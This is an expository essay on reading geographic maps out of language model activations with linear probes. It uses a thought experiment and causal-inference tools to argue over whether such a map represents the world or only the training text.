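# Counterfactual sensitivity as a test of whether a language model's internal map represents the world or only its training text

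## How a map of the world is read out of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text, one word at a time, from an enormous body of existing text. It is not given an atlas, yet researchers can use the numbers it computes when processing the name "Lisbon" to work out roughly where Lisbon is. They can do the same for tens of thousands of other places, and the plotted results look like a map of the world. Researchers disagree about whether that map represents the world or only the text about it. One proposed way to decide is to test the map's counterfactual sensitivity, meaning whether it would have been different if the cities had been somewhere else. Applying the test requires some understanding of what the map is and how researchers extract it.

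### Training, activations and probes

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. It assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the word that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. A large model repeats this over trillions of words and word fragments, which together make up its training text, or corpus. The weights stay fixed after training.

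Training on text might well leave traces of geography in a language model. *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) gives the example of two English towns, Loughborough and Market Harborough. The Wikipedia articles on both use the phrase "market town" in the first paragraph and the word "Leicester" in the second. Since similar words follow both names, training pushes the model towards processing the names in similar ways. The towns are near each other, which helps explain why their articles share these words.

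A model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each word, called the word's activation at that layer. In the smallest model discussed below, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, these 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space where distance and direction still make sense. Every place name gets such a point. The model's internal map is the arrangement of these points, from which the places' positions can be read.

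Reading it takes a probe: a second, much simpler model, usually linear, that a researcher fits to predict some property from the activations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the activation were a single number. For Nairobi it is 0.0, for Cairo 1.5, for Rome 2.1 and for Oslo 3.0. The true latitudes are −1, 30, 42 and 60 degrees. A straight line through these four points comes out very close to

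latitude = 20 × activation,

and that line is the probe. Whether it has caught anything general depends on how it does with cities that played no part in the fitting:

| Held-out city | Activation (invented) | Predicted latitude | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 2.4 | 48 | 38 |
| Singapore | 0.7 | 14 | 1 |
| Helsinki | 2.6 | 52 | 60 |

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. The mean of the three true latitudes is 33. Guessing 33 every time gives squared errors that add up to 1,778, while the probe's add up to 333, so R² is 1 − 333/1,778, or about 0.81. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. This probe puts Athens more than 1,000 kilometres too far north, even though 0.81 sounds excellent.

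A real probe has the same form with more terms: latitude ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆, where the a's are the numbers in the activation and the w's are the probe's own weights. A second formula of the same kind gives longitude. With thousands of weights, a probe can pick up coincidental patterns in the places used to fit it. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during fitting (ridge regression) and judge the probe only on places left out of the fitting. The researcher supplies the true coordinates for the fitting, and the language model never receives them.

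### The Llama-2 experiment

The dispute began with a result in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Critics of language models had asked for some years whether these systems learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world. To address this question, Gurnee and Tegmark took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map.

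Gurnee and Tegmark worked mainly with Llama-2, a family of models that Meta had released with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They left the trained models unchanged and fitted only the probes, which some later summaries get wrong. The distinction matters because finding coordinates in a model trained to output them would prove very little. Llama-2's training text almost certainly includes some written coordinates, since Wikipedia prints them for many places, but the models were trained only to predict the next word.

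The places came in three sets. The world set held 39,585 names of towns, natural features and structures whose Wikipedia articles had drawn at least 5,000 views over three years, "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" among them. A second set held 29,997 places in the United States, down to counties and colleges, and a third 19,838 locations in New York City, such as schools, churches and bridges. (Three further sets tested dates instead of positions.) Each name went through the model, usually on its own, and the researchers recorded the activation at the name's last word fragment, layer by layer. They fitted a linear probe on part of each set and scored it on the rest. At a layer 60 per cent of the way through the model, the held-out R² was:

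| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Larger models scored higher. Within a model, scores climbed through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible, nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher than linear ones (0.926 against 0.911 for the largest model on the world set), so a weighted sum of the activations can extract the positions. Asking the model for the place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random word fragments before the name lowered the scores.

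Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could seem to find a map even if the model had only a separate marker for each country, such as one that is active for French places. Because the probe is trained on coordinates, it could learn to weight each marker so that every place landed at the centre of its country. The geography would then be in the probe, and the model would hold only a list of countries. To check, they refitted the probe many times, each time leaving out one country. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions fall closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does, so chance gives 0.5. For the 70-billion model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a place's country was left out, which is clearly worse but still clearly better than chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others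 but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has something like its own coordinate system and that the probe memorises the conversion into ours. They conceded that a hierarchy of regional markers that don't follow national borders could still explain the result.

They concluded that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They said outright that a map of this kind is not a dynamic, causal model of the world, and that they had only conjectured, not shown, that it serves as the foundation of one. A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds, a question they explored with a few small experiments on individual neurons.

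### How much geography is in a score of 0.9

Two reanalyses from 2026 help interpret the headline figures. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the world experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model and got nearly the published score, 0.87. About half the predictions fell within 760 kilometres of the true location. Barenholtz then scored a hypothetical predictor that is given only each place's country and returns that country's average position. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any Llama-2 model, so R² on a world scale mostly measures whether predictions fall in the right country. Within countries, the model ordered places poorly, with a correlation between predicted and true position of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude (1 would be perfect, 0 no relation).

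That result seems to count against the map, but country markers do not fully explain the probe's performance either. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear rule could predict from country membership, R² fell to almost zero, yet a new probe fitted to the remainder ordered places within their countries at correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain some finer geography that R² barely reflects. Leaving out whole continents reduced the probe's accuracy more than leaving out countries did, to the point where it did worse than guessing the mean. The two hold-out results are compatible, because a missing country still has its neighbours in the fitting data, while a missing continent has to be placed by extrapolation.

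Part of the score does not require a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from the spelling of the names alone, using counts of letter sequences two to four characters long. This scored 0.61 for the world set, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. Spelling contains a lot of geographic information, especially because many entries name their state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg therefore calculates how much of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score a probe closes. For the 7-billion model on the world set, the share is (0.881 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or roughly 0.69. The shares range from 63 to 77 per cent across the world and United States sets, so the activations supply most of what spelling leaves unexplained there. For New York, the smaller model's 0.219 is below the spelling score and the largest model's 0.359 is within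 its margin of error, so the table's last column is not evidence of a city map.

### Newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, but the finding has carried over to later models, with some odd results. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024) fitted probes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct that predict a place's position in three dimensions, on a globe instead of a flat map. The predictions missed by an average of 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the test excluded about 7,000 of the 40,000 places whose country the model could not name.

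De Sabbata and colleagues did not use coordinates in the fitting. They ran about 20,000 place names from Britain, Italy and four American states through Mistral-7B, another open model. Using a standard statistic from geography, they found spatial patterns in which neighbouring places produced similar values. But their prompts added the province or state to each name, so part of the similarity may come from words the prompts shared.

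The most recent evidence from large open models comes from *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026). Berdnikov and Liokumovich gave seven models of 32 to 235 billion weights the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, in phrases such as "the closest constellation to X is". They predicted each object's position with a probe fitted on all the others. In six of the models, R² peaked at 0.65–0.85, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees at best. The activations of the seventh, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave a much weaker map. Yet when asked for coordinates, that model placed over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree. A model can evidently produce positions far more accurate than those this kind of probe recovers from its activations. The map also weakened in all the models when the prompts were about something other than nearness,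 whereas Gurnee and Tegmark reported that prompting made little difference for places on Earth.

Companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide activations, but some sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a whole text. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to rank places without a probe. They took a few example places from opposite ends of a scale, subtracted one group's embeddings from the other's to get a direction, and ranked other places along it. The rankings recovered meaningful geographic order.

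Recent language models still show little geographic detail below the level of the city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) coordinates inside Los Angeles and London and asked them to describe the surroundings. Before further training, two of the models did worse than descriptions picked at random, and the third did only slightly better. Training on local descriptions from Airbnb listings improved them considerably. This task goes from coordinates to words, so it doesn't directly repeat the New York test, but it also suggests that the models' geography is good only where people have written a lot.

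### What the map is a map of

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a paper map of Europe, the vehicle is ink on paper, and the content is about cities, for instance that Lisbon lies west of Madrid. Studying the chemistry of the ink would not reveal that the map represents Portugal.

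A map is more than a list of names because it has a structural correspondence with the world, which means that its parts can be matched to outside things so that relations among the parts mirror relations among the things. If we match each dot to a city, dots that are close together go with cities that are close together. The matching may involve a change of scale or a rotation. A map printed upside down without a scale bar still has the structure, and a reader who knows where three of the cities are can work out where the others are.

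In the language model, the representational vehicle is the set of activations for place names. Probing experiments show that these activations correspond to positions on the Earth, fairly well between countries and roughly within them. This map has no scale bar, so the probe supplies the scale, which is consistent with the probe having to memorise absolute positions.

A match between a model's activations and geography does not establish what its internal map represents, because the activations also match how people write about places. Loughborough and Market Harborough are close on the ground, and people also describe them in similar ways. Barenholtz found that simple counts of which words appear near each other already carry a good part of the geography, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains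 this mathematically. The internal map could therefore be about places or about how people write about them. With a paper map, we could ask the cartographer which was meant, but nobody drew the model's map, and a high R² supports both readings equally.

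## The thought experiment: the cities move and the text stays

In the real world, the cities' positions roughly match how people write about them. Barenholtz argues that to tell the two readings of the internal map apart, researchers need tests in which the property itself, here location, disagrees with the words people use. The most extreme such test is a thought experiment in which the cities move and the text stays the same.

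Suppose the cities of Europe were haphazardly rearranged, with Madrid in central Poland and Warsaw in central Spain, but the training text was word for word the same as ours. Every guidebook would still put Madrid south of the Pyrenees. The same model, trained on this text in the same way, would have an internal map identical to our model's, with Madrid in the south-west. Some people conclude that the map represents text and never represented geography.

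In the text-fixed case, the cities are elsewhere but the text is unchanged. If people instead wrote about the cities in their new locations, the text would change, and so would the model's map. To break the match between the map and the world, the move must change which cities are near each other. If Europe became its own mirror image, the distances between cities would stay the same, and the relations among the model's activations would still match the relations among the cities. A researcher could fit a new probe to the new coordinates and get about the same score as before.

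### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The training text, the architecture and the random seed fix the model's trained weights.
2. All of these are the same in both worlds.
3. So the internal map is the same in both worlds.
4. An internal state represents only what it is counterfactually sensitive to. That is, it represents a fact only if the state would have been different had the fact been different.
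5. So the internal map does not represent geography.

The architecture in premise 1 is the plan of the network: how many layers it has and how they connect. The random seed is a number from which the computer generates the weights' starting values and other random choices, such as the order in which the model meets the documents. Everything after that is arithmetic on text, and the position of Madrid does not enter into it except through what people wrote. (In practice, two runs with the same seed can differ slightly because of how the hardware rounds numbers, but those differences have nothing to do with Madrid either.)

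Whether the text is true also makes no difference to this process. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that if the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, next-word training does not correct the error. A model trained on the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" gets the same adjustment to its weights whether or not Spain exists.

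Premise 2 is a stipulation, so one can't object that the imagined world's text is different, even if one finds that world strange. Premise 3 then follows, because a place name's activations depend only on the weights and the input. This step doesn't require a theory of how geography gets into the weights, although Karkada and colleagues supply part of one. They prove that, in simple word-embedding models, statistical regularities in the text govern the geometry of the words' representations.

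The first three premises therefore hold for a model trained only on text, such as the Llama-2 models in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, but they need amending for most chatbots. After learning to predict text, chatbots are usually trained further to give the kind of answers that people prefer when comparing them. Raters may prefer an answer because it is true, as Williams notes, so the facts can also influence the weights through the ratings. A rater who lived in the relocated Madrid might mark down an answer that put the city in Spain. To keep the map the same, the thought experiment would have to hold the ratings fixed as well as the text, and also the photographs for a model that learns from them.

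The dispute is over premise 4. Someone who thinks that the map represents geography could accept the first three premises, which would also hold, with small changes, for a person who had learned where the cities are only by reading.

### What premise 4 asks for

Premise 4 has some intuitive support. Suppose someone has painted the mercury on a thermometer at 20 degrees. When the room happens to be at 20 degrees, the thermometer matches it. But most people would deny that it represents the room's temperature, and the obvious reason is that it would have shown 20 degrees anyway. The match seems like luck. The thought experiment suggests that the internal map is like the painted thermometer, because it would still show Madrid in the south-west if Madrid were somewhere else.

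The same facts about training have led people to opposite conclusions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Gurnee and Tegmark's result in *muddles about models* (2023). He described a system that had falsely claimed a woman interviewed the YouTube star MrBeast, and wrote that it had no model of what she had done with her life, "just correlations in word space". He thought AI systems still needed explicit models of the world built into them, despite the new maps. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, starts from a similar account of training. The months of the year form a cycle, nearby months appear in similar contexts, and a network that learns those contexts arranges the months in a circle. But because "all data is downstream of our heavily structured reality", Goodfire takes the circle to reflect the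 structure of the world.

Both sides accept that the model gets information about the world only through text. The thought experiment breaks the link between the world and the text but keeps the link between the text and the model. What to conclude when the map stays the same depends on premise 4. The whole disagreement is therefore about that premise, and it needs more support than one intuition about a thermometer.

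Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes two physically identical thinkers who learn about their surroundings only through language. One is on Earth and the other is on Twin Earth, where a different substance, XYZ, fills the rivers and is called "water". The first thinker uses "water" to refer to H₂O, and the second uses it to refer to XYZ. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why the same could not be true of language models, if they can refer to anything at all. If he is right, a model's internal state can be the same in two worlds and still be about something outside the model in each.

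Premise 4 gives only a necessary condition for representing something, so it can rule out candidates for what the map represents but can't confirm one. The popular conclusion that the map represents text needs the further premise that being sensitive to the text is enough to represent it. That premise looks doubtful, because the map is also sensitive to the random seed. A different seed would have produced different activations, yet nobody thinks the map represents the seed.

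### Swapping Madrid and Warsaw

A small example shows how much less accurate the map would become. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found a high correlation between the distances separating cities and the distances separating the activations for their names in DeBERTa-v2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Suppose a model's internal map of four cities is perfect, with distances between activations exactly proportional to distances on the ground. Now suppose Madrid and Warsaw trade places. The distances below are along the Earth's surface, rounded to the nearest 10 kilometres.

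| Pair | On the internal map (km) | On the ground after the swap (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris–Madrid | 1,050 | 1,370 |
| Paris–Berlin | 880 | 880 |
| Paris–Warsaw | 1,370 | 1,050 |
| Madrid–Berlin | 1,870 | 520 |
| Madrid–Warsaw | 2,290 | 2,290 |
| Berlin–Warsaw | 520 | 1,870 |

The two columns contain the same six numbers in a different order, so they have the same mean, 1,330, and the same sum of squared differences from the mean, 2,151,800. Multiplying the two differences in each row and adding up the products gives 226,900. The correlation is 226,900 divided by 2,151,800, or about 0.11, down from 1 before the swap.

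Even the remaining correlation of 0.11 overstates the map's accuracy, because the distances between Paris and Berlin and between Madrid and Warsaw did not change. Over the four distances that did change, the correlation is almost exactly −1. For example, the map places Berlin close to Warsaw and far from Madrid, although Warsaw is now far away and Madrid is close.

The choice of cities matters a great deal. If Berlin and Warsaw had traded places instead, the correlation would have fallen only to 0.81, because the two are near each other. In a real model, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, half of the places come out more than about 760 kilometres from their true positions. A move of 2,290 kilometres would stand out against errors of that size, but a move of 520 kilometres could easily be missed.

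The correlation would drop from 1 to 0.11 whether the map is about cities or about how people write, so the drop doesn't show that the map was about text all along. If the map is about cities, it now contains errors, since it puts Madrid 1,050 kilometres from Paris when the true figure is 1,370. If it is about how people write, it is as accurate as it ever was, and its correlation with the real geography has fallen because that geography no longer matches the writing. Anyone who says that the map has become wrong about Madrid has already accepted that it is about cities, because a map can only be wrong about something it represents.

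The distances in a printed atlas of Europe would also have a correlation of 0.11 with the new ones, yet it would still be an atlas of Europe, though a very inaccurate one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, similarly argue that a word can refer to a thing even when the speaker's picture of that thing is wrong. Someone who can't tell a beech from other trees still means beeches by "beech", partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts about which trees those are. Although this claim about words in a shared language doesn't automatically extend to a network's activations, it does show that something can be about a thing and still get it badly wrong.

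A defender of the argument could reply that the atlas is different because its cartographer would have drawn it differently if the cities had been elsewhere. That may be true, but this reply appeals to what the atlas is sensitive to, which is premise 4 again, so the map's inaccuracy adds no support to the argument.

### An outdated map and a map learned from false text

The example so far leaves open when the cities moved. They might have moved after people wrote the text and engineers trained the model, or they might always have been elsewhere. The text is the same in both cases, but the model's situation is very different.

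If the cities move after training, the text was true when people wrote it. Millions of people knew that Madrid was in Spain and wrote accordingly, and the model learned from what they wrote. Its map is now out of date because the cities moved while its weights stayed fixed. This problem isn't specific to text. A model trained on satellite images would have it too, and so would a traveller who last saw Europe before the move. If premise 4 counted against the map here, it would also count against every photograph, diary and memory of something that has since changed. Hardly anyone would accept that, so this version of the thought experiment is a poor basis for conclusion 5.

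Williams gives a similar example, but about a country's capital instead of a city's position, and a model's answer instead of its map. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. For a short while, the news does not spread widely, and most people also complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

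Whether the model's answer is now right depends on its task. If the task is to name Poland's capital, "Warsaw" is now wrong, even though nothing inside the model has changed. If the task is to predict what people are likely to write, "Warsaw" is still right. Williams uses the example to show that one has to settle which task a model performs before asking what its internal states represent, but does not conclude that models represent only text. The people in the story also write "Warsaw", but they are mistaken about Poland, and nobody would say their beliefs had been about sentences.

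In the other version, the cities were always elsewhere. Madrid has always been in central Poland, and the text has been false from the start. The atlases would be wrong, and so would timetables that have trains from Madrid reaching Toledo in about half an hour, weather reports that give Madrid hot, dry summers, and novels whose characters cross the Pyrenees to get there from Paris. Millions of people, many of whom live in the city, would all have to make the same mistake or conspire to deceive everyone else.

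Letting the two cities trade names as well as places would be an easier way to get the same text, but it would spoil the example. Everyone would call the city in central Spain "Madrid", so the text would be true and the map accurate. For the text to be false, "Madrid" has to refer to the city in Poland, perhaps because people first gave it that name, while everything they write about it describes a place in Spain.

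This version gives the argument more support than the first one did. The outdated map at least came from text by people who knew where the cities were. Here the real positions of the cities had no influence on the text, so they had none on the map. The map puts Madrid in Spain only because the writers did, which makes it much closer to the painted thermometer.

Even so, it doesn't follow that the map is about text. A person who read all these books and believed them would think that Madrid was in Spain. That belief would be false because of where Madrid is, so it would still be a belief about Madrid. Anyone who argues for conclusion 5 has to explain why a language model trained on the same books is not in the same position as that reader.

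## Two meanings of "if the cities had been elsewhere"

Guidebook writers say Madrid is in Spain because it is. If it had been in Poland, they would presumably have written that instead, and both the reader and the model would have learned something else. The thought experiment stipulates that this doesn't happen. But Premise 4 requires counterfactual sensitivity and doesn't mention the text, so whether the internal map meets that condition depends on what else changes along with the cities.

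### Counterfactual sensitivity

An internal state is counterfactually sensitive to a fact if the state would have been different had the fact been different. Similarly, some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). Barry Loewer proposed a related account of information, in which a state carries the information that something is so, given certain background conditions, if under those conditions the state would not occur unless it were so. The usual example is tree rings, whose number carries information about a tree's age, given ordinary growing conditions.

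Machine-learning researchers often measure something narrower, the effect of changing a network's input. *CI-JEPA*, a 2026 paper on image networks, is typical. It measures how far a network's internal representation of a flower image shifts when the background is changed or the centre of the flower is covered. By this criterion, a good representation shifts more when the flower changes than when the background does. For a language model, the counterpart would be to change the prompt. The thought experiment keeps the prompt "Madrid" and changes the world before training, so the change can affect the activations only through the weights.

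The thought experiment is unusual in another way, because it makes two suppositions at once: the cities are elsewhere, and the text is the same. Adding a supposition can reverse what follows. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that a match might have lit if someone had struck it, and yet not have lit if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. So these two claims need separate treatment:

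- If the cities had been elsewhere and the text had been the same, the map would have been the same.
- If the cities had been elsewhere, the map would have been the same.

Premises 1 to 3 establish the longer claim, but getting from premise 4 to the conclusion requires the shorter one, because premise 4 is about sensitivity to where the cities are. On the standard theories of counterfactuals, "if A, then C" follows from "if A and B, then C" together with "if A, then B". So the shorter claim follows from the longer one if we add that the text would have been the same if the cities had been elsewhere. The five-step argument doesn't include this added claim, which sounds false.

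### Which world to imagine

Whether it is false depends on how one assesses counterfactuals. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed a method that remains a standard one. One considers the possible world most like ours in which the supposition is true, or all such worlds if several tie, and checks whether the consequence holds there. In the closest world where someone strikes the match, the match is dry and the room has oxygen, because both are true in our world.

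A lot then depends on what counts as similar. Lewis originally proposed using ordinary overall similarity. This at first seems to favour a world where the cities are elsewhere but the corpus is the same, because that world matches ours in trillions of words of text.

But Kit Fine raised a problem for that proposal. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and an electrical fault prevents the war is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so overall similarity gives the wrong answer. The text-fixed case resembles the world with the electrical fault, because in both something has to stop the usual consequences.

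Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking the criteria for how similar a possible world is to ours. The most important is to avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid even small violations of those laws. Rough similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

Under this ranking, if Madrid had been elsewhere, the text about it would have been different too. Moving the whole city across Europe last year would take an enormous violation of the laws of nature. A tiny violation would be enough if it happened early, such as a few neurons firing differently in the head of whoever chose the site. History would then continue under the usual laws. Keeping the guidebooks' actual wording would count for almost nothing in the ranking, and it would require millions of writers to make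 mistakes, through either many more violations or an extraordinary coincidence.

The text would probably change by more than the text-follows case allows. With a different capital in a different place, centuries of European history would have gone differently, and there might be no Wikipedia or Llama-2. The text-follows case is a simplification in which the same sort of people write the same sort of books, and only what they say about the cities' locations changes.

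Lewis wanted his ranking to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it often fails to do so for irreversible processes, so it would be unwise to rest the verdict on the ranking alone.

Two examples discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy support the same verdict more simply. Jones always wears his hat when it rains, and on dry days he wears it at random. Today it is raining and he has it on. It sounds false that he would still have been wearing it if the day had been dry. Now suppose someone declines to bet on a coin toss and the coin comes up heads. It sounds true that they would have won if they had bet on heads. We hold the coin's result fixed because it had nothing to do with the bet, but we don't hold the hat fixed, because Jones was wearing it on account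 of the rain. The guidebooks are like the hat, since their contents depend on where the cities are. In some newer theories, a supposition removes whatever depended on the fact it replaces.

Kment reaches a similar result in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, on the principle that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer only if it has the same explanation in both. Our guidebooks put Madrid south of the Pyrenees because that is where it is. In the text-fixed case the same sentences must have some other explanation, so on Kment's principle the identical wording does not make that world any closer to ours.

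The best objection is that context matters. Lewis took W. V. Quine's examples, such as whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults had he been in charge in the Korean War, to show that a speaker's purposes help determine which worlds are relevant. Someone who says "suppose the text is the same" has made their purpose clear, and what they then say about the map is true, but it doesn't address premise 4 as stated. They could amend the premise to require sensitivity with the text fixed, but they would then have to defend the amended premise.

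The order in which people consider the two cases may also explain some of the thought experiment's appeal. Linguists have noticed that you can say "if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued" and then add that harm would have ensued if you had shirked yours too, but the pair sounds wrong in the opposite order. Similarly, once someone has raised the possibility that the text stays the same, it sounds awkward to say without qualification that the map would have been different if the cities had been elsewhere, even though that sounded fine before.

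### From the cities to the activations

The causal chain for a model trained only on text is:

positions of the cities → training text → weights → activations

Other things come in along the way. Writers' interests and mistakes affect the text, the random seed affects the weights, and the prompt affects the activations. But no arrow runs from the cities to the weights without passing through the text. (A model that also learned from photographs would have one.)

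Statisticians distinguish two effects that moving the cities could have. The total effect is the change in the map when everything further down the chain responds as it normally would. The controlled direct effect is the change in the map when someone also holds the text fixed at a particular value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl helped to formalise both. His paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) describes a direct effect as sensitivity to a cause "while all other factors in the analysis are held fixed".

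Let M(w) be the map that results when the cities are at positions w and the text follows. Let M(w, t) be the map that results when the cities are at w and someone has set the text to t. If w stands for the actual positions and w′ for the new ones, then

total effect = M(w′) − M(w)

controlled direct effect = M(w′, t) − M(w, t).

The second formula treats the cities and the text as two things an experimenter could set separately, which is how *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces controlled direct effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes these effects in terms of two interventions in a row. Here, the first would move the cities and the second would restore every sentence to what it was.

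*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of "the text stays the same". Someone might set the text to a chosen value, or the text might keep whatever value it would have had if the cities had not been moved. These can give different answers. In an example from Pearl, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug. The drug has an effect if a doctor fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, but none if the aspirin stays at zero, the amount the patient would have taken without the drug. The distinction doesn't matter for the cities, because moving them has no direct effect on a text-only model, whichever text is held fixed.

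A linear example, with invented numbers, makes the difference between the two effects concrete. Measure positions in kilometres east of some line. Suppose the position that the text suggests for a city tracks its real position with a coefficient of 0.8, and the map tracks the text with a coefficient of 0.9:

text = 0.8 × city + u

map = 0.9 × text + v

Here u and v stand for everything else, such as writers' mistakes and the random seed. If the city moves by one kilometre, its position in the text moves by 0.8 km and its position on the map by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 km, so the total effect is 0.72. The direct effect is 0 because the city's actual position doesn't appear in the second equation.

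Researchers use a three-step procedure to work out what would have happened to one particular city. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applies the same procedure to the influence of one artificial neuron on another. Suppose the city is at 1,000 kilometres, the text suggests 850 and the map places it at 780.

1. Abduction: find the background values that produced these figures. They are u = 850 − 800 = 50 and v = 780 − 765 = 15.
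2. Action: change the city's position to 2,000.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same u and v. The text now suggests 1,650 and the map has the city at 1,500.

The map has moved by 720 kilometres. In the text-fixed case, the second step also sets the text to 850, overriding the first equation, and the map stays at 780.

Now suppose that the first coefficient is 0 instead of 0.8, so that nothing in the corpus depends on where the cities are. The total effect falls from 0.72 to 0, while the direct effect stays at 0. So the text-fixed case gives the same result whether the training text is full of guidebooks or contains no geography. The direct effect would be nonzero only if the cities also affected the map by a route other than the text. For example, if the first coefficient were 0.8 again and the model had also learned from satellite images, with a direct coefficient of 0.1,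 the direct effect would be 0.1 and the total effect 0.82.

### Screening off

Because the text is the only route, anyone who knows the whole text learns nothing more about the map by finding out where the cities are. The text screens off the cities from the map. In symbols,

P(map | text, cities) = P(map | text).

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that half the towns in a country are in the west and half in the east. The text puts a town on the correct side 90 per cent of the time, and the map agrees with the text 95 per cent of the time. The chance that the map puts a western town in the west is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the chance that it puts an eastern town there is 0.14, so knowing where a town is helps a great deal in guessing where the map puts it. But if we know that the text puts the town in the west, the chance that the map does too is 0.95, wherever the town really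 is.

The map also carries information about the world. With the same numbers, when the map puts a town in the west, the town is in the west 86 per cent of the time, so somebody who had never seen the text could usually use the map to find the town.

Only the complete training text is sure to screen off the cities from the model's map. A summary of it, such as counts of which words appear near each other, can omit geographic information that the model learned from other features of the text. So a map more accurate than the counts would predict isn't evidence that the cities influenced it other than through the text.

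### The four combinations

The cities can be where they are or somewhere else, and the text can be as it is or different, which gives four cases. The last column uses the earlier example of Madrid and Warsaw trading places. It assumes that the map starts out perfect and that any new text is as informative as the old.

| Cities | Text | Map | Accuracy of the map | Correlation with distances on the ground |
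|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where they are | As it is | As it is | As it is | 1 |
| Moved | As it is (text-fixed case) | Unchanged | Falls | 0.11 |
| Moved | Gives the new positions (text-follows case) | Shows the new positions | About the same as before | 1 |
| Where they are | Gives false positions | Shows the false positions | Falls | 0.11 |

The map changes only when the text does, but it is accurate only if the text matches where the cities are. Moving the cities alone therefore makes the map as inaccurate as falsifying the text alone, while changing both together leaves it accurate. If only the text changes, someone has in effect forged the whole corpus. This is the only one of the three altered cases that an experimenter could produce, on a small scale, because it requires rewriting text without moving any cities.

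Comparing the first two rows gives the controlled direct effect, which is zero. This shows that the cities can affect the map only through the text. Comparing the first row with the third gives the total effect, which shows whether they do. The total effect is above zero only if people's writing varies with where places are, as studies of word counts indicate it does, and if the model learns that variation in training.

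On the ordinary way of assessing counterfactuals, the map very probably meets the condition in premise 4. If the cities had been elsewhere, the text would have been different, and so would the map. Premise 4 gives only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't prove that the map represents geography, but it does mean that premise 4 can't be used to reach conclusion 5.

### Why fix the text at all

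The text-fixed case is still useful because in the actual world the cities and the text mostly agree. When two causes normally vary together, experimenters try to change one while keeping the other fixed. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that might cause blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its total effect combines any direct harm with the benefit of fewer pregnancies. To find out whether the pill itself causes clots, researchers have to keep pregnancy fixed.

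Courts reason the same way about discrimination. In one ruling that Pearl quotes, the court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". An employer can't answer this by pointing out that, in a society with unequal schools, an applicant of a different race might have had different qualifications.

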